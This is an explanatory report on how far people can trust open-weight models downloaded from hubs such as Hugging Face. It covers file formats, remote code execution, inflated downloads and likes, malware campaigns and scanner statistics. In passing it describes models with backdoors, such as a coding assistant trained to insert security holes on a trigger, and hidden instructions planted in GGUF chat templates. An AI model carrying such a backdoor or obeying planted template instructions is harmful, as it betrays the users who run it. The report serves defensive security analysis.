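# Trust signals and provenance for downloaded model weights and fine-tunes

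## What are you trusting when you download a model?

A model hub is a public website where anyone can upload or download trained AI models. Hugging Face runs the largest one. When the chipmaker NVIDIA agreed to buy the company in September 2026, NVIDIA said the site had more than 3 million models and 18 million users. The models on a hub are open-weight, meaning people can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines, whereas a closed model such as Claude stays on servers its developer controls.

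Most people who pick a model from a hub go by its download count, its likes and the name of the account that published it. These are trust signals, things a person can see before using a model and takes as evidence that it is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on what the download contains and what can go wrong with it. Neither is obvious, because a model arrives as a bundle of quite different files and people use "safe" to mean several things.

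*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) put the site's size at about 2.1 million models in January 2026. It had therefore grown by roughly 900,000 models in eight months, or well over 3,000 a day, which is too many for anyone to inspect by hand. Smaller hubs, such as ModelScope and OpenCSG, work in much the same way.

Hugging Face's $12.93 billion sale to NVIDIA has not closed. As of 4 December, NVIDIA still planned to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would give NVIDIA a key distribution point for AI, as Stan reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Ownership affects trust because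 whoever runs a hub decides which signals its pages display and which files it scans. NVIDIA has promised to keep the platform open to every model builder. It also calls itself the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, so the sale would make one of the hub's most prominent uploaders its owner.

### Inside one repository

Each model on a hub has a repository, meaning its page and the files behind it. In the repository address moonshotai/Kimi-K2.6, the part before the slash is the namespace, which is the uploader's account name. Here the uploader is the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. The uploader chooses the part after the slash. Kimi K2.6 is a 2026 model, and Moonshot has since released newer ones, but its repository is a good example because it has nearly every part a repository can have.

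Most of the download is weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion of them, stored in 64 files. A short configuration file, config.json, specifies the model's structure for the program that loads it, including its 61 layers and its vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens (words and fragments of words).

For a common architecture, weights and configuration are enough, because the loading library, usually Hugging Face's Transformers, already contains the code for it. For a new architecture, the uploader adds Python files to the repository. To load the model, the user passes the repository's address to a function in the library, which downloads the configuration. An entry in the configuration points to a class in one of the Python files. If the user has set trust_remote_code to true, the library imports that file, and everything in it runs with the user's privileges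 on the machine. Siddiq and colleagues explain that this arrangement exists because every user would otherwise have to rebuild each new architecture by hand.

Legitimate developers also publish such code. The sample loading code on the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.6* has the option switched on. One of the Python files in the repository bears the name of a different lab, DeepSeek, so a user who trusts Moonshot may also be running code that originated elsewhere.

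The chat template is easier to overlook. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, every language model, whether or not it was trained for chat, continues a sequence of tokens. The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into a single sequence for the model to continue. It is written in Jinja, a templating language with Python-like syntax. According to Hugging Face's *Template writing*, a template goes through the messages in order, puts a marker for the speaker's role before each one and an end marker after it, and can finish by opening the assistant's turn so that the model writes a reply. The template for Kimi K2.6 has 112 lines. Because Jinja has conditions as well as loops, a template can insert text into only some conversations, and a person typing into a chat window normally sees none of that text. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has no Jinja template and uses a Python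 file to build the prompt instead, according to *Add chat_template.jinja, byte-exact with apply_chat_template (transformers + llama.cpp)*, a proposed change on the model's page.

The documentation is in a file called README.md, which serves as the model card and should cover the model's intended uses, limits, training data and test results. The file starts with a block of metadata that the hub displays, such as the licence, the datasets and the model it derives from. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes how the uploader fills in this block, either by hand or with a library that does it automatically. A field on a model's page may therefore be only the uploader's claim. The Kimi K2.6 repository also has eight small files that record benchmark scores in a structured form, including 80.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. All eight list the model card as their source,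 so they don't independently confirm its scores.

Finally, you are trusting the repository's history. Hugging Face keeps repositories in Git, a version-control system, and each saved change produces a new revision with its own hash. Repositories do change after release. The one for Qwen3-8B, a 16.4-gigabyte model from Alibaba, had 18 changes from five contributors at one point, and its licence file was added about three months after the configuration. A user who asks for a model by name alone gets the newest revision on the main branch. A reply in *How to properly handle model versions*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, recommends giving the hash of one revision, which the user has to do to get the same files each time.

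### Base models and what people make from them

"Base model" has two meanings. In the training literature, it means a model that has only been through pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which it learns to continue text from a huge corpus. On a hub, it means whichever model someone started from. The hub's own example of a base model, Zephyr 7B, is a further-trained version of another model. This report uses the hub's meaning from here on because it is the useful one for questions of origin.

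A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing one further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. The result is a full set of weights, all of which may differ from the original's. Hugging Face also has a category for merges, which combine the weights of two or more models.

An adapter is a small set of weights that changes a base model when the two load together. The usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA (up to a scaling factor). If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, under one per cent as many. An adapter repository usually contains these small matrices and a configuration file. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a teaching guide, lists the exact base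 model, its revision and the chat template as critical documentation for an adapter. An adapter does nothing without its base model, so its user relies on two downloads, often from two uploaders.

A quantised copy stores the same model at lower numerical precision to save memory. Released weights commonly take 16 bits each. Quantising to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of 16 levels within its block and shrinks the files to about a quarter of their size. Third parties do much of this work. For example, OsaurusAI's *Kimi K2.6 JANGTQ K* is a conversion of Moonshot's model that mixes 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit weights. Every weight file in it is new, so anyone who downloads it is trusting OsaurusAI to have converted the model faithfully and added nothing. The model card links to the original through a metadata field that any uploader can fill in.

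### Three file formats

Many older weight files, often ending in .bin, .pt or .pth, use pickle, Python's general-purpose format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calls to Python functions with arguments chosen by whoever made the file. An unrestricted loader lets the file call nearly any function on the machine, including one that runs system commands, so opening the file is enough to run its maker's code. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier research that found malicious pickle models in circulation, some of which stole credentials or opened reverse shells (connections that let an attacker run commands on the victim's computer).

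Hugging Face developed safetensors to remove that possibility. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a plain-text header. The header lists each block of numbers with its name, number type, shape and position in the file, and the numbers follow it. The format can hold short text notes but not instructions for a loader to carry out. This protects only the weight file, not the rest of the repository. All 64 weight files of Kimi K2.6 are safetensors, but the model still ships with Python code that runs on loading.

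GGUF is the file format used by llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and by the many applications built on it. One GGUF file holds the weights, usually quantised, along with the settings, the vocabulary and in most cases the chat template. The file contains no Python, but the template is a small program that shapes all of the model's input, so people who think they are downloading "just the weights" are usually downloading a program too.

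All of this assumes that the loading software works as intended. A flaw in it can let a maliciously crafted file do harm in any of the three formats.

### Four questions behind the word "safe"

People who ask whether a model is safe may have any of these in mind:

1. Does loading it run hostile code?
2. Are these the files the uploader published?
3. Is the uploader who they seem to be?
4. Does the model behave as described?

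A reassuring answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the other three. Suppose someone trains a coding assistant to leave a security hole in certain programs and publishes it as safetensors, with no Python files. Loading it runs no hostile code, but the model is still harmful, and the account that published it may still be posing as a well-known lab.

A download can be malicious even if the files arrive exactly as the uploader published them. In one scenario from Siddiq and colleagues, the attacker copies a harmless model, hides a reverse shell in its Python code and uploads the result to their own account as an improved version.

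An account's name is weaker evidence of who runs it than it appears. DeepSeek Community is an unofficial Hugging Face account that hosts models derived from DeepSeek's. Its page discloses this, but a hurried reader could still mistake it for the company's own account, deepseek-ai. Even when the real lab runs an account, the model a user loads can be unsafe. Siddiq and colleagues note that honest contributors who know little about security sometimes ship unsafe loading code. They also describe an attacker who replaces the copy in a user's local cache while the repository on the hub stays clean. A hijacked account is harder to spot because it keeps its namespace, badge and download count, but it fails question three, which is about the person uploading, because that person is now an intruder.

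Finally, a model's good behaviour does not rule out any kind of attack on the machine. The doctored copy with the reverse shell can keep the original weights untouched, so it will match the original on every benchmark and give its user no reason to look for a problem. The fourth question is also the hardest to answer by trying a model out, because a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger) does not show in ordinary use.

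Different questions therefore call for different evidence. File scanners mostly address the first question, and behavioural tests mostly address the fourth. The main tools for the second and third are cryptographic.

### Hash, signature and attestation

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint computed from a file of any size, and changing a single byte of the file gives a completely different hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a value 64 characters long, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share one. Weight files are too large for Git, so hubs keep them in separate storage and put a small pointer file for each in the Git history, as Hugging Face's *Xet* explains. OmniGenBench's *Model & Dataset Downloading* prints one of these pointers, which is three lines long and includes the SHA-256 hash and size of the real file. Because the hash of a revision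 covers the pointers, and the pointers contain the hashes of the weights, one short string fixes every byte in the repository. But a hash can only show whether a file matches a reference value, and if that value comes from the same page as the file, an attacker who controls the page can replace both.

A signature ties a hash to the holder of a private key. The signer uses that key to compute a value from the hash of the files, and anyone with the matching public key can check the value but cannot produce it. If the check passes, the holder of the private key approved exactly these files, and nobody has altered them since. This improves on a bare hash because the proof does not depend on where the files came from, so a copy from a mirror or a colleague's disk also passes. The check does not establish whose key it is, whether a thief was using it, or whether the signer had any good reason to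 approve the model, so an attacker can validly sign a model that opens a reverse shell.

An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact. It contains the artefact's hash, so that nobody can move the statement to a different file, and a claim, for example that a particular build system produced these weights from a particular revision of a base model. A chain of attestations can make up a model's provenance, the record of who made it, from which base model and data, and by what process. The base-model field on a model card may make the same claim in one line of text, but an attestation adds protection against later edits and a signer who is answerable for the claim. Whether the claim is true still depends on what the signer could know, and a build system's record of its own inputs is more reliable than a form the uploader filled in afterwards.

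## What do downloads, likes and trending ranks measure, and how easily are they faked?

Developers often choose software by how popular it looks. On GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, users can star a project, much as they can like a model on Hugging Face. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which practitioners used star counts to decide which projects to adopt, often giving them more weight than any other factor. It also cites research showing that stars correlate only moderately with actual use and don't predict whether a project will last. The paper suggests that developers keep relying on stars because there is no obvious replacement.

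In *All models on Hugging Face, sorted by downloads*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) called the download ranking a reasonably good guide to which models are easiest to run on your own computer. That is a sensible use of the ranking, because a model that thousands of people have loaded will probably load for you too. But a model that loads without errors isn't necessarily safe, since a malicious one can steal your passwords as it loads. A large number of earlier users is reassuring only if some of them would have noticed a problem and reported it, and Hugging Face's download count doesn't measure the number of users.

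### How Hugging Face counts a download

A model can have dozens of files, so counting every file requested would turn one download into many. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site avoids this by counting only requests for certain "query files". By default, the main query file is config.json, a short configuration file. A software library can register a different rule for its own models. For the nemo library, the hub counts requests for any file ending in .nemo.

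Every GET or HEAD request for a query file adds one to a model's download count. A GET request fetches the file. A HEAD request fetches only details about it, such as its size, and programs use it to check whether a saved copy is still current. The count can therefore go up without anyone downloading the model's weights.

Hugging Face counts downloads differently for GGUF repositories. Each GGUF file is complete in itself, so every file downloaded counts. If a repository offers the same model at ten levels of quantisation, someone who copies the whole repository adds ten downloads. Hugging Face accepts this because most people take only one file.

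Repeat downloads by the same user also count. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, a guide for organisations that publish models, warns that the figures "are not deduplicated by user". If a company's automated tests request a model's configuration 50 times a day, they add 1,500 downloads in 30 days, the same as if 1,500 people had each tried the model once. The rule for datasets is stricter: according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, the hub counts everything that one IP address downloads from a dataset within five minutes as a single download. The hub's rules for models mention no such merging.

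The hub's own systems have also added to download counts. In an old forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why a private model had 11 downloads when its uploader had only looked at its page. Someone confirmed in a reply that Hugging Face's hosted service for trying out models was raising the counter when it loaded them, and promised to see whether the site could exclude those loads.

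Separating people from machines requires request-level logs, which most users can't get. Hugging Face sells them as an add-on to its most expensive business plan, and an organisation can buy them only for its own repositories. Each line shows the type of request, the country, the software that sent it and a scrambled user ID or IP address. So apart from Hugging Face, only a model's publisher can find out how many separate users it has, and the publisher of a malicious model is the attacker.

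The hub keeps two download totals, one for the last 30 days and one for all time. The 30-day figure falls when interest fades, but the all-time figure has fallen too. A user who recorded it every day reported the problem in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026). Between 8 and 13 June 2026, the all-time count fell by 3.6% for one Qwen3.5 model, 8.6% (1.7 million downloads) for another and 10.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hugging Face staff called it a known issue that they were working on.

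Download counts can be too low or too high. In *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, an uploader described two models that had shown no downloads for months. Hugging Face's support team helped find the cause, and the count appeared once the uploader removed a tag from the models. In *Report*, a comment on one model's page, llama-anon asked whether the model's 758 million downloads in a month were a counter fault. That would be about 42 downloads for each of the site's 18 million users.

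Repeat downloads can inflate a count substantially even when no one is trying to cheat. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, recalculated the download counts of its plugins after finding an error in how it treated non-unique downloads. One developer's plugin dropped from 30,000 downloads to 10,000, according to the support thread *I have found that the download volume of plugins is decreasing every day*.

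### Likes and the trending list

Likes are a better record than downloads in one respect, because each like belongs to an account. An outsider can look at who liked a model and judge whether they seem to be real people, which is impossible with the public download count.

The trending list ranks models by recent attention, but Hugging Face has published little about how. Sylvain Lesage of Hugging Face compiled a dataset of each day's top 20 trending models. According to its documentation, which gives no formula, the list reflects the likes users gave in the last week, and some people might be tempted to generate fake likes. When a user asked for the criteria in the forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, the only answer came from another user, who guessed that the site had not published them. Programmers can request any model's trendingScore, according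 to the thread *Model download statistics*, but they don't receive the calculation behind it.

If the trending list is based mostly on recent likes, it is easy to manipulate. An attacker only has to get more likes than other models are getting that week, rather than match the total a famous model has built up over the years.

### The fake OpenAI privacy filter

In May 2026 a malicious repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found it on 7 May and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The repository imitated Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI release. Its model card was a near-exact copy of the original and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to copy the repository and run one of two files, start.bat or loader.py.

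The second of these began with decoy code that printed fake training output. It then called a function whose name suggested it checked file integrity, but the function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command led, after several more steps, to a program that stole browser passwords, cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the command failed silently.

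The repository had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer sorted the accounts behind the likes by the form of their names:

| Form of account name | Accounts |
|---|---|
| First name, last name and three digits | 504 |
| Adjective, noun and four digits | 153 |
| Anything else | 10 |

More than 98% of the accounts have usernames that fit one of two templates, which strongly suggests that a program created them. The names alone are not proof, because many real people have similar usernames and HiddenLayer doesn't report how common they usually are among people who like a model. Some of the same accounts also followed another account, anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories with an almost identical malicious loader on 24 April.

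HiddenLayer concluded that both totals were "almost certainly artificially inflated". It gave no breakdown of the downloads and did not explain how the attackers raised them. Under Hugging Face's published counting rules, a HEAD request that transfers almost no data can count as a download. 244,000 downloads in 18 hours is just under four a second, which one ordinary computer could generate unless Hugging Face has filters that its documentation doesn't mention.

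The number of victims is therefore unknown. A victim had to download the files, follow the instruction to run them and be using Windows, and the download count measures at most the first of these. Even if most of the downloads were fake, the number of victims was not necessarily small, because first place on the trending list puts a repository in front of a great many real people. The fake activity was presumably meant to get it there.

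### Fake Qwen2 models

A second campaign ran from September to October 2026. Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, writes that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The attacker presented them as small test versions of Qwen2, an older Alibaba model, and targeted people with GPU servers who run models through the programs Xinference and GPUStack. If the user had switched on trust_remote_code, which lets a repository's Python files run, the malware started before any model loaded.

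The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained a script instead of a model. The script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. By 28 October the repository had 28,412 downloads, and Hugging Face's automated scans had not flagged it. After Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts behind the first wave, another 19 repositories appeared within days.

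There is good reason to doubt that qwen2-tiny's download count represents thousands of people, because that many people would probably have noticed that the repository contained no model, and apparently they didn't. The whole campaign had a little over 32,000 downloads, of which the other 30 repositories shared only about 4,000. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reported an earlier fake Qwen2 repository with no weights and a similarly modest total of 108 downloads in three days. The attacker may have inflated the count for qwen2-tiny, but a hundred servers that each requested the configuration ten times a day would innocently produce the same number in about four weeks.

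Antipov notes that Pluto Security's researchers warn against treating download counts as counts of infected servers. The best evidence of real victims comes from outside the hub. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in the cryptocurrency Pearl. The researchers also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in.

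Reports on malicious models sometimes count downloads as victims. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total and called those downloads victims in the title. The main campaign used GGUF files, so one person who copied a whole repository could account for several downloads.

### Six million suspected stars

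The evidence of fake popularity on Hugging Face comes from individual cases. The best evidence of how it works at scale is a study of all of GitHub.

StarScout, a tool built by He and colleagues, was designed to find fake GitHub stars. The researchers reasoned that a seller who has promised stars by a certain date can either use throwaway accounts or keep a stock of accounts and have them star one customer's project after another, and that both methods leave traces. They ran StarScout on a public archive of GitHub activity that included 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024.

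StarScout looks for throwaway accounts that have starred exactly one repository and taken at most one other action, in that same repository on the same day. A real person might also do this by signing up, starring a friend's project and never returning. The tool therefore ignores these accounts unless at least 50 suspect stars have gone to the same repository. The researchers chose 50 because sellers often treat it as their minimum order.

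The test for reused accounts looks for groups that act in lockstep. A group must have at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, and each repository must have received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within a 30-day period. The period can differ between repositories, so one might get its 25 stars in March and another in May. Checking every possible group would take far too long, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook has used against fake likes. It starts with a few repositories and repeatedly adjusts the time window to find the largest group it can.

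Together the two tests flagged about six million stars as suspicious, 4.93 million of them through lockstep. Some had gone to well-known projects that had probably never bought any, since fake accounts also star famous repositories to look normal. He and colleagues therefore kept a repository only if suspect stars made up more than 10% of its total and if, in at least one month, it received more than 50 suspect stars and they made up most of that month's stars. This left 3.81 million stars in apparent campaigns, involving 18,617 repositories and 301,000 accounts.

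The researchers tested StarScout on a malware network that others had already exposed, and it detected 81% of the 847 repositories and 76% of the 15,672 accounts. It is harder to measure how many of its detections are wrong, because nobody outside GitHub can confirm that a particular star is fake. The researchers instead checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts GitHub no longer hosted. About 90% of the repositories were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample, and 57% of the accounts, compared with 3.5%. This is good evidence that StarScout finds repositories involved in some kind of misconduct, but weaker evidence that their stars are fake, because GitHub may have removed the repositories for spreading malware without checking who starred them.

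Most of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats. GitHub's archive doesn't keep their contents, but similar repositories that were still online contained malware, so He and colleagues infer that most of the deleted ones did too. They then read a sample of the pages of the 1,783 repositories that were still online. In the random part of that sample, 31% were spam or phishing. AI and language-model projects formed the largest category that wasn't obviously malicious, and many of them came from academic papers or start-ups. Fake stars are therefore a bad sign, but some people buy them only to impress investors or employers.

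Fake-star campaigns on GitHub peaked in July 2024, when about one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had one. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories with such campaigns ever appeared on GitHub's trending page, although the archive of that page covers just five programming languages and must have missed some.

The researchers also asked whether fake stars attract real ones. They used a statistical model that predicts a repository's new real stars in one month from the real and fake stars it gained before, while allowing for fixed differences between repositories. The results are percentage changes:

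| If a repository has 1% more | New real stars a month later | Two months later | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real stars | +0.36% | +0.15% | +0.10% |
| Fake stars | +0.07% | +0.03% | −0.04% |

Fake stars helped projects grow for less than two months, with about a fifth of the effect of real stars. After that, they were associated with slightly slower growth. The researchers warn that this is a correlation, since an inexperienced developer, for example, might both buy stars and fail to keep a project interesting.

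For a start-up, buying stars is a waste of money. An attacker has less reason to care, because about 84% of the repositories with fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days, so most were gone before any penalty could set in. The model also measures new stars, whereas an attacker wants people to run a file. A monthly average can't show how many people were fooled during the one week a malicious repository was active.

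### What fake popularity costs

GitHub stars are easy to buy. He et al. found about a dozen sellers with a simple web search, and these sellers usually offer stars in batches of 50 or 100. Some trade through messaging apps or on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. People can also get stars without paying by joining exchange groups, whose members star each other's projects, and companies have offered gifts to anyone who stars their projects. GitHub's rules forbid all of these practices.

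Attackers who control enough accounts can exchange stars among them without a seller, as a recent campaign shows. On 1 December 2026 the security company JFrog reported 1,559 GitHub repositories that advertised game cheats and led to malware, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware Lures* (2026). The repositories belonged to 1,557 accounts that the attackers had registered in mid-November. Those accounts gave each other around 340,000 stars, or more than 200 per repository. The attackers published the newest wave of repositories in about 11 hours, one every half minute.

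The same campaign put up 3,501 pages on Hugging Face as Spaces, which normally host demonstrations of AI models but can also show an ordinary web page. The pages sat on 175 older accounts, some of which the attackers had apparently hijacked. Antipov's *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (2026) reports that Hugging Face has since blocked the pages JFrog identified. The campaign's large numbers are counts of pages and repositories, as The Hacker News points out, and nobody knows how many people it harmed.

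On Hugging Face, fake likes also require accounts, and the privacy-filter attackers seem to have had at least 657. They only had to acquire these once, since the same accounts can like any number of other repositories. HiddenLayer doesn't estimate what the accounts cost. The download count, often in the hundreds of thousands, is the most impressive-looking number on a model's page, but it is probably the easiest to fake because downloading a public model doesn't require an account.

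### How much of this applies to model hubs?

The privacy-filter case shows that people fake popularity on Hugging Face to spread malware, much as they do on GitHub, using crowds of similar-looking accounts that promote a repository for a very short time. One case can't show how common this is. The figure of one in six popular repositories comes from GitHub's worst month in the study, and Hugging Face has different users, moderators and rewards for ranking highly. Its share of fake likes could be much lower or much higher.

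StarScout's method would probably work on likes. Its main algorithm was designed for Facebook likes, and the data on model likes similarly link accounts to the things they like. The method would need a dated record of who liked what across the whole hub. Its thresholds would also have to change, because the minimum of 50 reflects what GitHub's star sellers offer. Until someone tries it, the closest alternative is to inspect the accounts that liked a model, as HiddenLayer did.

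It is less clear whether GitHub's experience with trending pages applies to Hugging Face. He et al. found few campaigns on GitHub's trending page and took this as a sign that its algorithm filters out most fake popularity. Hugging Face's algorithm let a day-old fake reach first place. That is only one failure, and we don't know how many other attempts the site stopped, but it means that a place on the list doesn't prove Hugging Face has checked the likes behind it.

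Whether fake likes attract real users is also untested on model hubs. The effect could be stronger there than on GitHub, where a suspicious developer can check a project's bug reports and code contributions to see whether it is active. Many model repositories have little of either, so visitors must rely on the counts and the uploader's name.

The GitHub study's tool, StarScout, can't check public download counts because it relies on the account and date attached to each star, and download counts include neither. A visitor who sees 244,000 downloads therefore can't tell whether they came from that many people or from one computer over a weekend. Hugging Face has the request logs, so it could search them for similar signs of faking and publish a count of separate users.

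## How many models are malicious, and are popular ones safer?

A high download count is evidence of safety only if malicious models are less likely than harmless ones to be downloaded often. Checking this requires knowing which models are malicious, but published counts of malicious models on Hugging Face range from five to more than 50,000.

The totals differ mainly because researchers searched for different things and set different standards for counting a model. A model is malicious if someone built it to do harm. It is vulnerable if it contains something that could be used for harm, whatever its maker intended. It is suspicious if a scanner matched a pattern also found in malicious models and nobody has investigated further.

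### Why one scan found five and another 51,700

One of the largest scans found the fewest malicious models. In a scan for the security site Malspark on 26 November 2026, Düzgün checked all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, the work of two attackers. All five hid instructions in the chat template of a GGUF file, and some also hid a program in the file. The count leaves out malicious pickle files, so a better comparison is with the 226,310 repositories that held GGUF files. That gives a rate of about one in 45,000, compared with one in 655,000 for the whole hub.

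The scan also counted only what was online that day. Hugging Face removes malicious models when it learns of them, and it had removed the fake OpenAI privacy filter months earlier. A count of all malicious uploads during 2026 would be higher.

The security company Protect AI, which scans Hugging Face's models in partnership with the site, published a far larger number. *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or about one repository in 27. Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, regardless of intent, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. That rule is sensible for deciding what to block, but most of the files it counts will probably never do damage.

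The total also depends on how many kinds of problem the scanner can detect. In an earlier count of just over 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that could run arbitrary code, or under 1%. The later share is nearly 4%, but the company had added checks and support for more file formats in between, so the rise doesn't show that models became more dangerous.

There is good evidence that most scanner warnings are false alarms. JFrog (2025) analysed all the models that Hugging Face's pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and judged more than 96% of them harmless. Many contained getattr, an ordinary Python function for looking up part of an object by name. JFrog also found more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog was announcing its own scanner, so it had a reason to criticise existing ones. But *I Don't Care How You Hide It,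 I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports a similar result. Four other scanners together flagged 565 of 10,000 models, and the researchers confirmed only eight as malicious.

### Running the models to see what they do

Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model while recording the system calls the model makes. It reports a model only if it detects a harmful sequence of actions, such as the steps that open a reverse shell.

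Researchers ran ModelShield on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and confirmed 41 as malicious, or about one in 2,600. They found none among 30,000 models from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, another hub. By 19 August they had scanned a further 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones, a similar rate.

This is about 18 times Düzgün's rate, for several reasons. Nearly all of the 41 used pickle or a format that can contain it, which makes an attack much easier than GGUF does. They were also recent uploads, and Hugging Face would presumably have removed some of them before a later scan. The biggest reason may be the definition of "malicious". Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware: the fake Qwen2 repository with 108 downloads, and a fake adapter that collected information about the user's computer and sent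 it out. Many of the others were probably tests or demonstrations. In a separate check, the researchers added a model to their list of attack patterns because it ran a command that normally only creates an empty file.

If only the two real-world cases count, the rate falls to one in 52,500, close to Düzgün's. With counts as small as two and five, the similarity may well be a coincidence.

ModelShield also missed three of the eight malicious models in the sample of 10,000. It runs on Linux, so it can't detect a payload that works only on Windows, like the one in the fake privacy filter.

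### Older scans and a count of lookalike names

The best-known figures date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. Hugging Face had fewer than 800,000 models then, and more than half of them used pickle.

In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) describe MalHug, a scanner that extracts suspicious code from pickle and Keras files and traces what it would do. (Keras is a library whose models can include custom Python code.) They found 91 malicious models among 705,991 repositories, though 133,058 of those contained only a description and a settings file. Some of the 91 were harmless demonstrations by researchers. Ten came from one account and were labeled "for research use", although they opened connections to outside servers. Zhao, Hou and colleagues classed GGUF as a safe format, so MalHug would have passed all five models that Düzgün found.

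JFrog's figure of about 100 comes from a scan of PyTorch and Keras models in early 2024. Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines* (2024) reports that the figure excludes false positives, by which JFrog meant only that all of these models contained hidden functions. According to HITB (2024), a security news site, JFrog called ten of the models "truly malicious", and most appeared to be harmless proofs of concept.

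In a study published in 2025, researchers compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded and found 1,574 possible typosquats. A similar name is weak evidence of an attack, because people who fine-tune or convert a model usually keep part of its name. The researchers found suspicious or harmful characteristics in 10.4% of the lookalikes, or about 160 models.

| Count | What it searched for | Hits | What a hit meant | Rate |
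|---|---|---|---|---|
| Düzgün, November 2026 | Hidden instructions and programs in GGUF files | 5 | Malicious | 1 in 45,000 GGUF repositories |
| Ali and Case, March–May 2026 | Harmful actions when a model runs | 41 | Malicious behaviour, probably including tests | 1 in 2,600 new uploads |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | Features that could be dangerous | 51,700 | Vulnerable or suspicious | 1 in 27 repositories |
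| Typosquat count, 2025 | Names like those of the top 100 models | 1,574 | Suspicious | 1 in 650 models |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 (history) | Malicious code in pickle and Keras files | 91 | Malicious code, including demonstrations | 1 in 7,800 repositories |
| JFrog's scan, 2024 (history) | Malicious code in PyTorch and Keras files | About 100 | Hidden functions, about 10 truly malicious | Unknown |

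### What happens to models that scanners flag

A flagged model matters more if people use it. Nguyen, Le and Babar traced 16,977 flagged models into other people's software in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Their list comes from Protect AI's public database in January 2026. It is a third as long as the company's total from nine months earlier, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

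The researchers count a model as vulnerable if the database lists it under any of these headings:

- **Deserialisation threats:** code in the file that runs when someone loads the model.
- **Backdoor threats:** changes to the model's structure that produce manipulated output when a trigger appears.
- **Runtime threats:** unsafe operations or hidden logic that run while the model is in use.

The paper's definitions mention malicious code, but the list comes from a scanner that does not check for intent. The researchers acknowledge that their results depend on how reliable these automatic labels are. Given the false-alarm rates above, most of the 16,977 are probably harmless.

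A GitHub search for each model's exact name found that 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, were mentioned in at least one project. The names appeared in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories. The most common was a tiny test model published by Hugging Face. The next was a sentiment classifier by the user lxyuan, which has more than 655,000 downloads and appears in 449 repositories. The paper refers to "confirmed malicious artifacts" when it discusses these models, but its evidence against the classifier is a scanner's warning about the model's pickle file.

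Flagged models also reach people who have never heard of them. The researchers found 185 software packages from projects that mention a flagged model. Most were container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. They also found 657 flagged models in 1,239 of Hugging Face's demonstration Spaces.

The researchers traced fine-tunes of flagged models using the base-model field that uploaders fill in. They found 419 models derived from 136 flagged ones, and scanners had flagged 43 of the 419, about 10%. Across the whole hub, the share is under 1% (16,977 flagged models out of roughly 2.1 million online that month). A derivative of a flagged model therefore seems much more likely to be flagged than a typical model on the hub.

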